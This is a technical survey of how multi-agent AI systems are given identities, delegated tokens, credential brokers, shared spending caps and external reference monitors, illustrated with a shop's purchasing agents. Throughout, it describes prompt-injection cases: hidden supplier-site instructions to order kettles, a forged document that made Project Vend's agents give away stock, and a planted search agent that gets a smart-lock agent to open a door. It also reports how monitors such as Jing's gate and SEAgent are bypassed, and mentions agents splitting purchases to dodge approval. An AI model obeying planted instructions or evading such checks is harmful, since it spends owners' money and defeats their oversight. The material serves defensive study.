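Delegation helps prevent one form of the confused deputy problem, such as an agent showing an employee salaries he isn't allowed to see. A delegated token identifies the employee the agent is acting for, so the HR database can refuse the request. This doesn't protect against a hostile email, because the agent would follow the attacker's instruction using a token that identifies its legitimate user.

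*AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a service that takes the user's token and gives the agent its own token, which includes the user's identity, so the agent never takes over the user's credentials. It also describes a custom version that puts the agent in the token's `sub` field and the user in `onBehalfOf`. The token-exchange standard puts the user in `sub`, so a supplier that reads only `sub` would apply the agent's permissions to AWS's custom token and the user's permissions to a standard one.

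Several drafts from 2026 try to make tokens represent delegated agents more consistently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications represent delegated actors inconsistently across token types. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes using `act` for the agent and `sub` for the party it represents in tokens passed along a chain of services. Both are single-author drafts, not standards, so operators cannot assume that a supplier supports them.

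### A sub-agent that may only ask for prices

Suppose the owner asks the purchasing agent to restock blue kettles and lets it order from suppliers A, B and C, three of the shop's six. The agent starts a sub-agent to ask supplier B for prices. The sub-agent should not be able to order anything or to contact A or C. Assume for now that the suppliers accept tokens from the shop's authorization server.

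The purchasing agent's software exchanges its token with the server for one that covers only price requests to supplier B. The table shows this token beside the purchasing agent's two possible tokens.

| Field | Purchasing agent, restocking overnight | Purchasing agent, on the owner's instruction | Sub-agent, asking for prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | purchasing agent | owner | owner |
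| Current actor (`act`) | none | purchasing agent | sub-agent |
| Earlier actor (nested inside `act`) | none | none | purchasing agent |
| Services (`aud`) | A, B, C | A, B, C | B |
| Operations (`scope`) | quote, order | quote, order | quote |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

The purchasing agent has six permissions, because it can request prices and place orders at each of three suppliers. Attenuation leaves the sub-agent with only the permission to request prices from supplier B. If B's website contains a hidden instruction to order 55 kettles, the sub-agent may try to obey it, but B will reject the order because the token does not cover orders. Supplier A would reject a price request from the sub-agent because the token is only for B.

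The narrow token restricts what the sub-agent can do directly, but the sub-agent can still report a false price to its parent, which has permission to order. Its effective authority therefore extends to the parent's orders.

A token can also grant more than the operator intended. Under the standard, a token covers every listed operation at every listed service. If a sub-agent should order from supplier A but only request prices from supplier B, it needs two tokens, because a single token listing both operations and both suppliers would also let it order from B.

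The scope field is a list of words whose meanings each service defines, so a spending limit of €1,000 requires either a word that the supplier interprets as that limit or a separate check. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a login standard, includes an optional field for constraints such as time limits and restrictions on resources. The proposal requires only the identity of whoever delegated most recently, and recommends a description of the delegation's purpose.

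Jones and colleagues let the authorization server issue a narrower token but leave the policy to each deployment, so the shop's server has to refuse a sub-agent's token that is wider than the parent agent's. The standard also requires suppliers to base their decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. Supplier B therefore cannot refuse the sub-agent on the grounds that a suspended purchasing agent started it.

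Revocation has a similar gap. An exchange does not tie the new token to the old one, so if the owner cancels the purchasing agent's token at 10:01, a sub-agent whose token lasts until 10:05 can keep acting for four minutes. A deployment can cancel the sub-agent's token too, as the capability system of Tran-Truong and colleagues does, but the standard does not require this. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the parent narrow a token without contacting the server. This saves time but makes revocation harder, because the server may have no record of the narrower token.

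Longer chains also need a reliable record of who delegated to whom. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating this record across several exchanges. Their draft defines six profiles for this, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

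AWS also describes systems in which each sub-agent has its own role, which the parent takes on before starting the sub-agent. AWS recommends including the parent's identifier in the session name so that the log shows the chain from parent to sub-agent. This does not by itself make the sub-agent's role narrower than the parent's, so the operator has to compare the two. If the price agent's role also covered orders, a parent without permission to order could place an order through the price agent.

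### The cost of a shared credential

The owner could avoid most of this work by giving all three agents one account for the mail server, the suppliers and the bank, but she could then no longer tell which agent took an action, revoke one agent's access or set limits for each agent.

AWS lists a single service account for several agents among its anti-patterns because it makes incidents harder to investigate. Suppose the three agents share an account and a supplier's log shows an order for 55 kettles at 02:14. Any of them could have placed it, so the owner has to work out what happened from the agents' own records, which may be incomplete or wrong if an attacker controlled one of them.

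The owner can stop the unknown agent only by changing the password, which stops all three. She may hesitate while customers' emails pile up. Before she restarts the other two, she has to give them the new password without letting the failed agent read it. Microsoft says that shared secrets make revocation "slow and incomplete".

The shared account must also have every permission that any of the agents needs, so each agent holds all seven permissions directly, even if the agents share no files. The mailbox agent can now place an order itself, without going through the stock list. A €3,000 cap on the account would apply to the agents' combined spending, so one agent could use all of it.

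AWS recommends a role for each type of agent, so five copies of a mailbox agent might run under one role and have the same permissions. Session names can distinguish the copies in the log, but editing the role to reduce one copy's access would reduce it for all five. The tags that mark a caller as an agent do not appear in every log event, so AWS recommends searching by role name first.

### The credential broker

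Even when each agent has its own credentials, a model can still reveal one, for example by copying a password from its context into an email reply or the agent's notes. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the language model access to any credential, although the agent's runtime may hold them. This protection is weak if the agent can run commands on the same machine, because a command might print the file where the runtime keeps its key. A credential broker avoids this by holding the secret in a separate service.

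For the kettle order, the purchasing agent sends the broker a request without a password. The broker checks which agent is calling and compares the request with that agent's rules. If the rules allow the order, the broker adds the password for supplier B, forwards the request and records it. The supplier's reply goes back to the agent without the password. An attacker who takes over the agent gets no password to use from another computer or after the job has ended, and the owner can block the agent's access at the broker.

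The broker also helps with suppliers that accept only a password, a case the earlier example left out. It can let the purchasing agent place orders at Supplier B but allow the sub-agent only to ask for prices. Supplier B sees one login for the whole shop, so the owner has to rely on the broker's log to tell the agents apart. If either agent can also reach the supplier through a browser that is still logged in, it can bypass the broker's limits.

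Bu (2026) argues for a similar division in a message to the mailing list of the IETF group working on the draft. Even if prompt injection confuses the component that makes plans in natural language, the component that uses the credentials still has a narrower policy to enforce. Project Navi, a small company, applied the idea to programming agents in its response to NIST. Its proposed design puts the untrusted agent, the broker and a privileged program called the runner in three separate containers, and includes a step for a person to give informed consent.

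An agent that never sees a secret can still make harmful requests through the broker. If the rules allow any order of up to €1,000 from supplier B, the broker will add the password to an order for 55 unwanted kettles. If the rules also let the agent create an API key on the supplier's website, the reply will contain a new credential that the agent can use without the broker. The owner has to block that operation or have the broker remove the key from the reply.

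A broker can undo the separation between the agents. It holds the secrets of all three, so an attacker who controls it can act as any of them, and if it crashes, all three stop. If it does not verify which agent is calling, each agent can use every credential, as if they shared one login.

AWS offers a token vault that stores access tokens separately for each agent and user, so an agent working for one customer cannot fetch another customer's token. But the agent does retrieve the token it needs, so the operator still has to keep that token away from the model.

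### Personal assistants that log in as their user

Running a personal assistant under the user's own identity has practical advantages. Every service can apply the rules it already has for the user, and the assistant cannot open a document that she cannot open. A separate account would need access to her calendar, mail and files, and someone would have to update it whenever her own access changed. An assistant might file a receipt and then move a meeting, so the permissions it needs would come close to the user's own. Mogull accepts that personal desktop agents may legitimately need broad access because they act as the user. The user is also often present to approve or stop an action.

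These advantages shrink when the assistant works unattended or when the user can reach far more than the task requires. Mogull gives the example of coding agents, which may use a developer's credentials to reach production systems, so an attack on one can cause damage far beyond the laptop. When an assistant clicks through websites in the user's browser, those sites also can't easily tell its actions from hers. AWS lists reusing human credentials as an anti-pattern because the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in the logs.

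A delegated token preserves the main advantage, because services can still treat the user's permissions as the upper limit. They can also log the assistant separately and give it less access than the user has. But each service has to support such tokens, and many websites offer only a login page.

The shop has little reason to let its agents inherit the owner's identity, because they have fairly narrow jobs and run unattended. If all three logged in as the owner, they would share a credential with even wider permissions than an account she created for them.

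### Current guidance and its limits

Official and platform guidance largely agrees on separate identities, narrow permissions, short-lived access and detailed logs. The security community OWASP (2025) lists identity and privilege abuse third in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, and connects it with leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a vendor's summary, adds two examples, login keys that remain in an agent's memory and delegation between agents without a limit on scope.

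All of this advice rests on reasoning rather than measurements of its effect. AWS rates the risk of ignoring its recommendations as high but gives no incident rate. OWASP drew on input from more than 100 experts and organisations, which shows what specialists worry about but not how much each remedy helps. The argument about attribution holds without such figures because it follows from how a shared credential works, but data would be needed to determine how much damage separate identities prevent.

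The main differences concern what counts as one identity and how settled each document is.

| Guidance | Status in October 2026 | Identity for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | guidance for its own platform | a role for each type of agent |
| Microsoft | published in July 2026 | a stable identity for each agent, with a named owner |
| Kasselman and colleagues | adopted by an IETF working group and replaced by a successor draft | exactly one identifier for each agent |
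| Booth and colleagues (NIST) | concept paper, with a practice guide planned | an open question |
| OWASP | published in December 2025 | isolated identities, in Aikido's summary |

Adoption by a working group means that the group has taken on the document, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard. The OpenID Foundation maintains the widely used OpenID Connect login standard. Its *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) introduces a paper, compiled by its community group on identity management for AI, on how organisations can authenticate and authorise agents while keeping them accountable. Existing standards work fairly well for one agent that uses several tools inside one company, but less well when agents delegate to sub-agents or call other companies' services, as the purchasing agent does with every order.

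NIST has so far asked more questions than it has answered. In its concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. Their proposed project would begin with agents inside a company and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover a supplier's sales agent that negotiates with the shop's purchasing agent. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. He is due to present the next steps on 10 November 2026.

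Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. In a mistake Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broad access because redesigning the role takes longer. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, regular reviews, and a new approval whenever the agent's work changes materially.

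Reviewing one role at a time can still miss risks that come from combined permissions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks harmless, but together they allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft therefore recommends tools that analyse permissions together. For the shop, that analysis would have to include the stock list and the order file as well as the agents' roles.

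## How spending limits are set and enforced across several agents

If an operator gives two agents copies of the same budget, they can spend twice as much, even though copying a permission to both does not widen it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a case in which two sub-agents hold the same narrow permission but only one of them may spend the last dollar. If the shop's purchasing agent gives two sub-agents a token each for one order of up to €1,000, a supplier will accept both tokens, and together the sub-agents can spend €2,000. A limit across several agents therefore needs a shared balance that all of their spending reduces, and software that refuses requests once the balance runs out.

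### What a budget limits and who can enforce it

*BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict their own costs, separates the tokens a model generates (the internal budget) from the costs an agent commits to in its environment (the external budget). The shop's purchasing agent might use a few cents' worth of tokens to place a €720 order, so a token cap barely limits what it pays suppliers.

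| What the budget limits | Who can refuse further use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid to others | payment provider, bank or card network; a broker that holds the payment credential | payments from an account that the limit does not cover |
| Model tokens | model provider; a gateway that the operator runs | use during the delay before the provider updates its total |
| Computing time | cloud provider; the software that runs the sandbox | storage and other standing resources that keep costing money |
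| Number of calls | the service that receives the calls; the agent's runtime | a few calls can be very expensive |

Many agent frameworks limit only the number of steps, which operators sometimes rely on to control costs. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this practice on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a spending cap of about half a cent. In frameworks that counted steps or turns, the agent spent up to fourteen times the cap because the model's replies were longer than the setting allowed for.

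### Limits written in the prompt

The easiest way to set a budget is to state it in the agent's instructions, which may influence the model but cannot block a purchase. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes a warning from the prompt for a small shop that Anthropic let its model Claude run in 2025: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0".

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, compared stating a limit with enforcing it. They gave a coding agent 136 short buggy programs and ran it four times on each program under five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens per run. When the researchers enforced it, separate software blocked any call to the model that might exceed it. One condition added an irrelevant sentence, about as long as the budget sentence, as a placebo.

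| Condition | Runs that fixed the program | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, with placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget stated and enforced | 57.9% | 609 |

When the prompt only stated the budget, the agent used six times that amount on average. In 121 of the 544 runs, it continued until it hit a 40,000-token safety ceiling that the prompt did not mention, and these runs account for most of the average. So the stated limit failed mainly when the agent kept trying without success, which is when an operator most needs a limit.

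No run exceeded the hard cap, but the cap also stopped runs that would have succeeded. The share of fixed programs fell by 20 percentage points, while the tokens used per fixed program fell to about a twelfth. Telling the agent about the enforced cap did not help it plan, since it did no better than with the placebo sentence. Nabi and colleagues used small open models and short programs, so the figures may differ for stronger models and longer tasks. *BAGEN* offers a possible reason why stating a budget has so little effect: agents systematically underestimate how much they will use.

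### Provider limits that stop spending

Model and cloud providers offer both hard caps and alerts, sometimes on the same settings page. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an organisation or project that reaches its monthly limit receives errors only if someone has switched on "Enforce a hard limit". Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a similar choice between a spend cap and an alerts-only budget. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace, which groups keys and usage. Mistral rejects requests once the workspace reaches that cap.

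Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* lists a monthly spend limit separately from an email notification, but doesn't describe what happens to requests once the limit is reached. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that operators can run themselves. The gateway caps each developer's spending by day, week or month, and refuses the next request after the developer passes the cap.

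| Service | Hard limit applies to | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | organisation or project | spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Google Cloud | one service in one project | requests under way finish, and the customer pays for them |
| Anthropic, Console | workspace | no limit for the default workspace |
| Anthropic, gateway | developer | the request that passes the cap still goes through |
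| Mistral | workspace | the cap is monthly, so one bad day can use all of it |

Most of these caps apply to a project or workspace. If the shop's three agents use separate keys in the same project, each can be identified by its key, but all three share one limit. To cap each agent separately, the owner has to give each one its own project or workspace. On Google Cloud, an agent that uses both the Gemini models and the Cloud Run computing service needs a cap for each service.

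Delays in enforcing spending caps can be expensive. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announced project caps with a delay of about ten minutes and made users responsible for spending in that time. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported charges growing by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100. Rate limits reduce this exposure by restricting how many requests or tokens a project can use per minute. Google Cloud also warns that a cap lifted by hand will not trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount.

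Providers also change what their limits do. In *15th May 2024*, Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly spending cap for OpenAI projects that rejected requests once it was reached. A customer later wrote in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed project limits now only sent notifications. OpenAI's current documentation again describes hard limits. An operator can check whether limits are enforced by setting a very low one on a test project and seeing whether the provider refuses requests.

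### Runaway costs on record

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and confirmed 63 reports of budget overruns between 2023 and 2026. In one, a loop in the step that condenses the agent's history cost a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code $235 in four days. The largest loss, also for a single user, was about $2,150. Khan's wider catalogue has 110 entries, including feature requests and gaps that developers acknowledged. The most common cause in it was an agent retrying a failing step (27 entries), and another 11 entries involved an agent handing work to several others.

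These counts don't measure how often agents overspend, because Khan chose the projects partly for their reports of such problems. He then examined 20 popular projects without that filter and found possible cases in 12, but only one person classified those reports. Nabi and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, but they tested one agent at a time on short tasks. Nobody appears to have made a controlled comparison of how much several agents overspend in ordinary use with and without a common cap.

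### Five agents and one pool of money

Suppose five agents share a pool of $100, and each wants to buy something for $80. If all five check the balance at nearly the same moment, they each see $100 and go ahead, spending $400 in total. This is a race condition, meaning the result depends on the order in which simultaneous steps run. Language models make it more likely because a call can take many seconds, during which other agents can read the old balance.

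The solution is to reserve money before spending it. A ledger outside the agents divides the pool B into available (A), reserved (R) and spent (S) amounts, so that A + R + S = B at all times. Each purchase takes three steps.

1. **Reserve.** The agent asks for at most m dollars for a purchase with a unique number. In one indivisible step, the ledger checks that m is no more than A and moves m from A to R. If A is too small, it refuses. If it has seen the purchase number before, it repeats its earlier answer and reserves nothing more.
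2. **Execute.** The payment software sends the order with the purchase number and a maximum charge of m. The seller treats a second order with the same number as a repeat.
3. **Settle.** When the seller confirms a charge of c, the ledger moves c from R to S and returns m − c to A. If the seller proves that it made no charge and cannot make one later, all of m returns to A. If no answer arrives, m stays in R.

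"Indivisible" means that no other request can read or change the balance between the check and the move. Once the first agent reserves $80 of the $100, only $20 is available, so the ledger rejects the other four requests. If the purchase costs $74, the ledger returns the unused $6, which raises the available balance to $26.

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that each made a 23-unit model call against a shared budget of 60 units. Without a lock on the shared balance, all three calls went ahead in each of 30 trials, for a total of 69 units per trial. When the software checked the balance and reserved the cost of the call in one locked step, no trial exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race causes overspending but not how often it happens in practice. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, likewise distinguishes a preliminary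 check, which reserves nothing, from a reservation that the system stores before it sends the request.

Reserving can also block calls that the budget would cover, because the ledger must set aside the most each call could cost. Khan's software reserved 31 units per call, so it admitted only one of the three, although two would have cost 46 units in total. Across a larger set of calls, its default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. The reservation can also be too small for reasoning models, because providers may bill for hidden tokens that the caller's output limit does not cover.

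### When the seller's answer is lost

Step 3 keeps money reserved when no answer arrives because, as Zhu and Wang show, releasing it after a while can lead to overspending. For example, two workers, A and B, are each allowed one payment. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost, so the controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the pool. B uses that allowance for a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because the software cannot tell whether the seller never received the order or has carried it out and the reply is late.

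Some money may therefore stay locked indefinitely. *Agent libOS* instead charges the full reserved amount when the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, which also prevents anyone from spending it twice.

If the ledger runs on two computers that lose contact, both could approve purchases using the same remaining money. Zhu and Wang prove that both can safely keep working only if each received its own share of the budget beforehand. They tested their protocol with a model checker and by deliberately crashing a small two-process system, but not in a working business. Their guarantee also requires every payment to pass through the ledger's gateway, so it does not cover a purchasing agent that can still log in to a supplier and pay with a saved card.

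### Budgets for sub-agents

Nested budgets keep a sub-agent's spending within its parent's budget, just as attenuation keeps its permissions within its parent's. If an agent spends c itself and gives its sub-agents budgets b₁, b₂ and so on, then c + b₁ + b₂ + … must not exceed the agent's own budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes software that checks this sum for the whole tree of agents before any of them calls a model.

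When a parent agent gives a sub-agent a spending allowance, the amount must come out of the parent's own allowance so that the two cannot spend the same money. *Concordat* (2026), a system for programming agents, works this way, but an early version mistakenly accepted negative allowances. A parent with $100 could give a sub-agent −$50 and end up with $150.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests dividing a budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to the agents' requests, up to a cap set by a coordinator. It also suggests holding back a reserve, typically 10–15%, and returning unused money to the pool. For example, with a 10% reserve and an equal split, the purchasing agent would keep €300 of its €3,000 and give each of three sub-agents €900. A sub-agent that finishes after spending €400 returns €500, which leaves €800 available for the others.

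Dividing a budget too finely can stop all work. When Khan split a budget of 60 units into three shares of 20, no sub-agent could reserve the 31 it needed, so none ran. With a total of 100, all three ran and together spent 69. *Agent libOS* avoids fixed shares by charging each expense to the agent and to every agent above it. Sub-agents can then use whatever the parent has left, but the software must update several balances for each expense.

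### Splitting a purchase below the approval threshold

Suppose the operator wants to approve any purchase over $50, and an agent needs something that costs $240. If the agent makes five purchases of $48, none of them needs approval. The agent may be avoiding the rule deliberately, but spending can also be split this way when a parent agent gives five sub-agents one part of the job each. Separate accounts make the split harder to notice, because each account shows a single ordinary purchase.

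The approval rule therefore has to use a total across all the operator's agents. With a seven-day total, the first $48 purchase passes, but the second would bring the total to $96 and needs approval, so the operator sees the request after spending $48 instead of $240. The software must update the total in the same indivisible step as the reservation. Otherwise, five simultaneous purchases could each be checked against a total of zero and pass.

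It is hard to decide which purchases to add together when checking them against an approval threshold. A separate total for each supplier misses a purchase split among five suppliers, but a single total for all purchases would soon pass the threshold, and the owner would then have to approve every box of envelopes. A weekly cap is cruder but doesn't depend on recognising related purchases. A shop's purchasing agent with a €3,000 cap cannot spend more than that in a week, however it divides its orders.

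### Signed payment authorisations

Payment companies are developing ways to state spending limits that sellers and payment providers can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed authorisations called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. If the buyer is present, she approves a closed mandate for one basket and amount. Its signature covers a fingerprint of the merchant-signed checkout, so nobody can use the mandate for another purchase.

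If the shop's owner will be away, she first signs an open mandate that states her conditions, such as spending up to €1,000 on kettles until Friday. The open mandate includes the purchasing agent's public key, so the mailbox agent cannot use it. When the purchasing agent has filled a basket, it signs a closed mandate with its own key. The company that holds the payment details checks the closed mandate against the owner's conditions before issuing a payment token for that checkout. Verifiers must reject expired mandates and reused closed mandates. An open mandate can cover several purchases only if its conditions allow this and the purchases stay within its cumulative limits.

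The spending limits apply to each mandate separately, so an owner who signs three mandates for €1,000 each has authorised €3,000. To keep the total lower, she has to track spending across all three in her own ledger.

A valid signature also does not make a purchase sensible. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of AP2 with prompt injection, notes that the protocol controls which payment goes through but not how the agent chose it. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight as high in at least one type of system. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a system they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment. An attacker who plants false information in a product catalogue need not forge anything, since the deceived agent will sign the bad purchase. The amount and expiry date in the owner's mandate then limit her loss.

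The card networks have similar schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token for the agent and let the cardholder set conditions on how the token is used. The network or the bank can then decline a payment regardless of what the agent's software does.

### Project Vend and its supervising agent

An operator might also ask a second agent to watch the first one's spending. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tried this in the office shop whose prompt warned of bankruptcy. In the first phase, a single agent, Claudius, ran the shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial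 decisions needed Seymour Cash's approval.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. Seymour approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than a hundred. Anthropic did not publish the value of each kind of concession, so we can't tell whether the total fell. A budget that covered only discounts would have shown a large improvement. The owner needs one limit on everything the shop gives up, for the same reason that an approval threshold needs to apply to the total across purchases.

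The shop began to make money, though Anthropic suspects this may have been in spite of the supervisor, Seymour. Claudius also received newer models, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts those instructions among the most effective changes. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Because so much changed at once and there was no comparison shop, the trial cannot isolate Seymour's effect.

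The agents Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many weaknesses. Both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. The trial did not test how the agents would handle direct payments, because Claudius had no access to a payment interface and had to check with a person before buying anything.

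The supervisor's authority also depended on what the agents believed. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested "Big Mihir" instead, after a colleague. Claudius apparently confused naming the supervisor with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, so the people running the project had to intervene. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested the shop, the agents received a forged document stating that the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions. Seymour eventually accepted it, and the shop gave away its stock. A hard cap on giveaways in the checkout software would have limited that loss even with both agents deceived.

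## Experiments on enforcing permissions outside the model

Operators can enforce permissions with a program that no forged document can override, much as checkout software enforces a hard cap. The program compares each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a file or sending an email, with written rules, then runs the action, refuses it or asks a person. Security engineers call this program a reference monitor.

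Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, require complete mediation, as Saltzer and Schroeder did, and also require that the facts a monitor uses are accurate. Their monitor, FORGE, intercepts tool calls and web requests, but code that opens its own network connection can bypass it. A monitor also allows any harmful action that its policy permits.

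### A gate between the agent and the operating system

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, divides the handling of each action among four roles. A planner drafts the action. A policy gate applies 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor runs the action only after checking its approval, and an auditor regularly reviews the log for unresolved entries. Jing assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent outputs but cannot change the gate, the rules or the log.

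The agent can submit either a shell command or a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths and values of a set type. Structured requests are easier for the gate to check, because many different shell commands can do the same thing. For example, a rule that protects a folder may miss a command that reaches it through a link, an abbreviated name or a short Python program.

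Each approval covers only the exact bytes that will run. Suppose the shop's bookkeeping agent gets approval for a script that archives old invoices, then replaces it with a script that deletes them. An approval that only named the script would still cover the new version. Jing's gate records a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The executor recalculates the digest before running the script and refuses if it differs. It also marks the approval as used, so the agent cannot use it again.

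Jing added both checks after tests exposed the gaps. In one test of an earlier version, two of seven substitutions deleted a decoy file. After the repair, none of the seven ran.

The full benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberately broken set-ups. Jing fixed the cases in advance and used them to compare eight versions of the system. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of disguised attacks that a version permits. It excludes five attacks that could never have run, leaving 117. The table shows five of the eight versions.

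| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Four roles, without the digest check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| Digest check added | 30.8% | 0% |
| Operating-system sandbox added | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The digest check made no difference to disguised commands, but it raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61% to 90%. The sandbox accounts for the final fall to 7.7% and for all of the refused harmless tasks. Jing attributes those refusals to a mismatch between the gate, which let agents write to a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which let them write only in the session's working folder. The 11.1% is six of 54 tasks, so it is imprecise (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%).

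The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real one, 66 gave a usable result and five of those had an effect, a rate of 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five effective attacks among the 94, but none of them was among the five that occurred, so an operator could not have used the simulation to find out which attacks to fix. In one of the five, the real sandbox let a command delete a file on another drive, although it blocked writing there.

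The headline figure also excludes the openly dangerous operations. Jing lists a "false allow" rate of 23% for the full version, apparently 17 of those 74 operations.

For comparison, Jing gave three models a prompt that required approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times. By majority vote, they permitted between 90% and 100% of the disguised attacks among those cases. But Jing counted every request for approval as granted, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. A model that asked for approval of an attack, as the prompt required, was therefore counted as permitting it. If the shop's owner answered the requests herself, she might refuse many of these attacks. The same counting rule applies to the gate, so the 11.1% does not include the work of answering requests about harmless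 tasks.

The models were also inconsistent. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The gate always gives the same answer for the same action and rules.

In one of Jing's smaller tests, 9.7% of log records disappeared when two programs wrote to the log at the same time, and 31.3% disappeared with eight programs. A file lock fixed this. Without one, an operator running several agents could have a log too incomplete to show which of them acted, even if each agent had a separate identity. Jing did not test agents that work together to get past the gate.

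### Following information between agents

Jing's gate checks an action but not what prompted it, so it treats an order for 40 kettles the same whether the idea came from the owner or from a hostile email. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a monitor that tracks where information came from. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules determine how agents may use their permissions.

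While a task runs, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each agent, tool and database has fixed labels, which for a tool include, for example, how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trustworthy. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for paths that match a rule and then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

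Ji and colleagues demonstrate SEAgent on a confused deputy attack. A user installs a search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent cannot operate the lock itself, but without protection the smart-lock agent carries out the request. SEAgent labels the search agent as unverified and the unlocking tool as highly sensitive. It blocks the call because one of its rules forbids an unverified agent from reaching any tool of more than low sensitivity, even through other agents.

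Beyond this case study, Ji and colleagues ran larger tests using two public collections of prompt-injection attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They extended InjecAgent to include text planted in databases. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. An earlier design, IsolateGPT, which puts each tool in its own compartment, let through 0.8%. When planted database text reached the central planner that IsolateGPT's compartments share, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, while SEAgent stopped them all.

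SEAgent refused few harmless tasks. In a test with 52 tools, it raised two false alarms, both in tasks that needed at least three tools, and these affected 5% of such tasks. Each time, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could then plant instructions there.

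When the component that carries information from one task to the next was also switched on, the agent made the correct tool calls 68% of the time, compared with 73% for an unprotected agent. Tasks with one tool used about 35% more tokens and took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. In a test with teams of five and nine agents, SEAgent used fewer tokens than the unprotected system and completed slightly more tasks overall. But Ji and colleagues left out the labels and policy enforcement in that test, so it did not measure how much useful work the rules would block in a team.

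The fixed labels would also cause trouble in the shop. SEAgent clears its graph after each task, so when the purchasing agent reads the stock list on Thursday, the graph may no longer show that a line came from Monday's email. A hostile line can then lead to an order if the owner has marked the list as trusted, while the rules that Ji and colleagues tested would block every order based on the list if she has marked it as untrusted.

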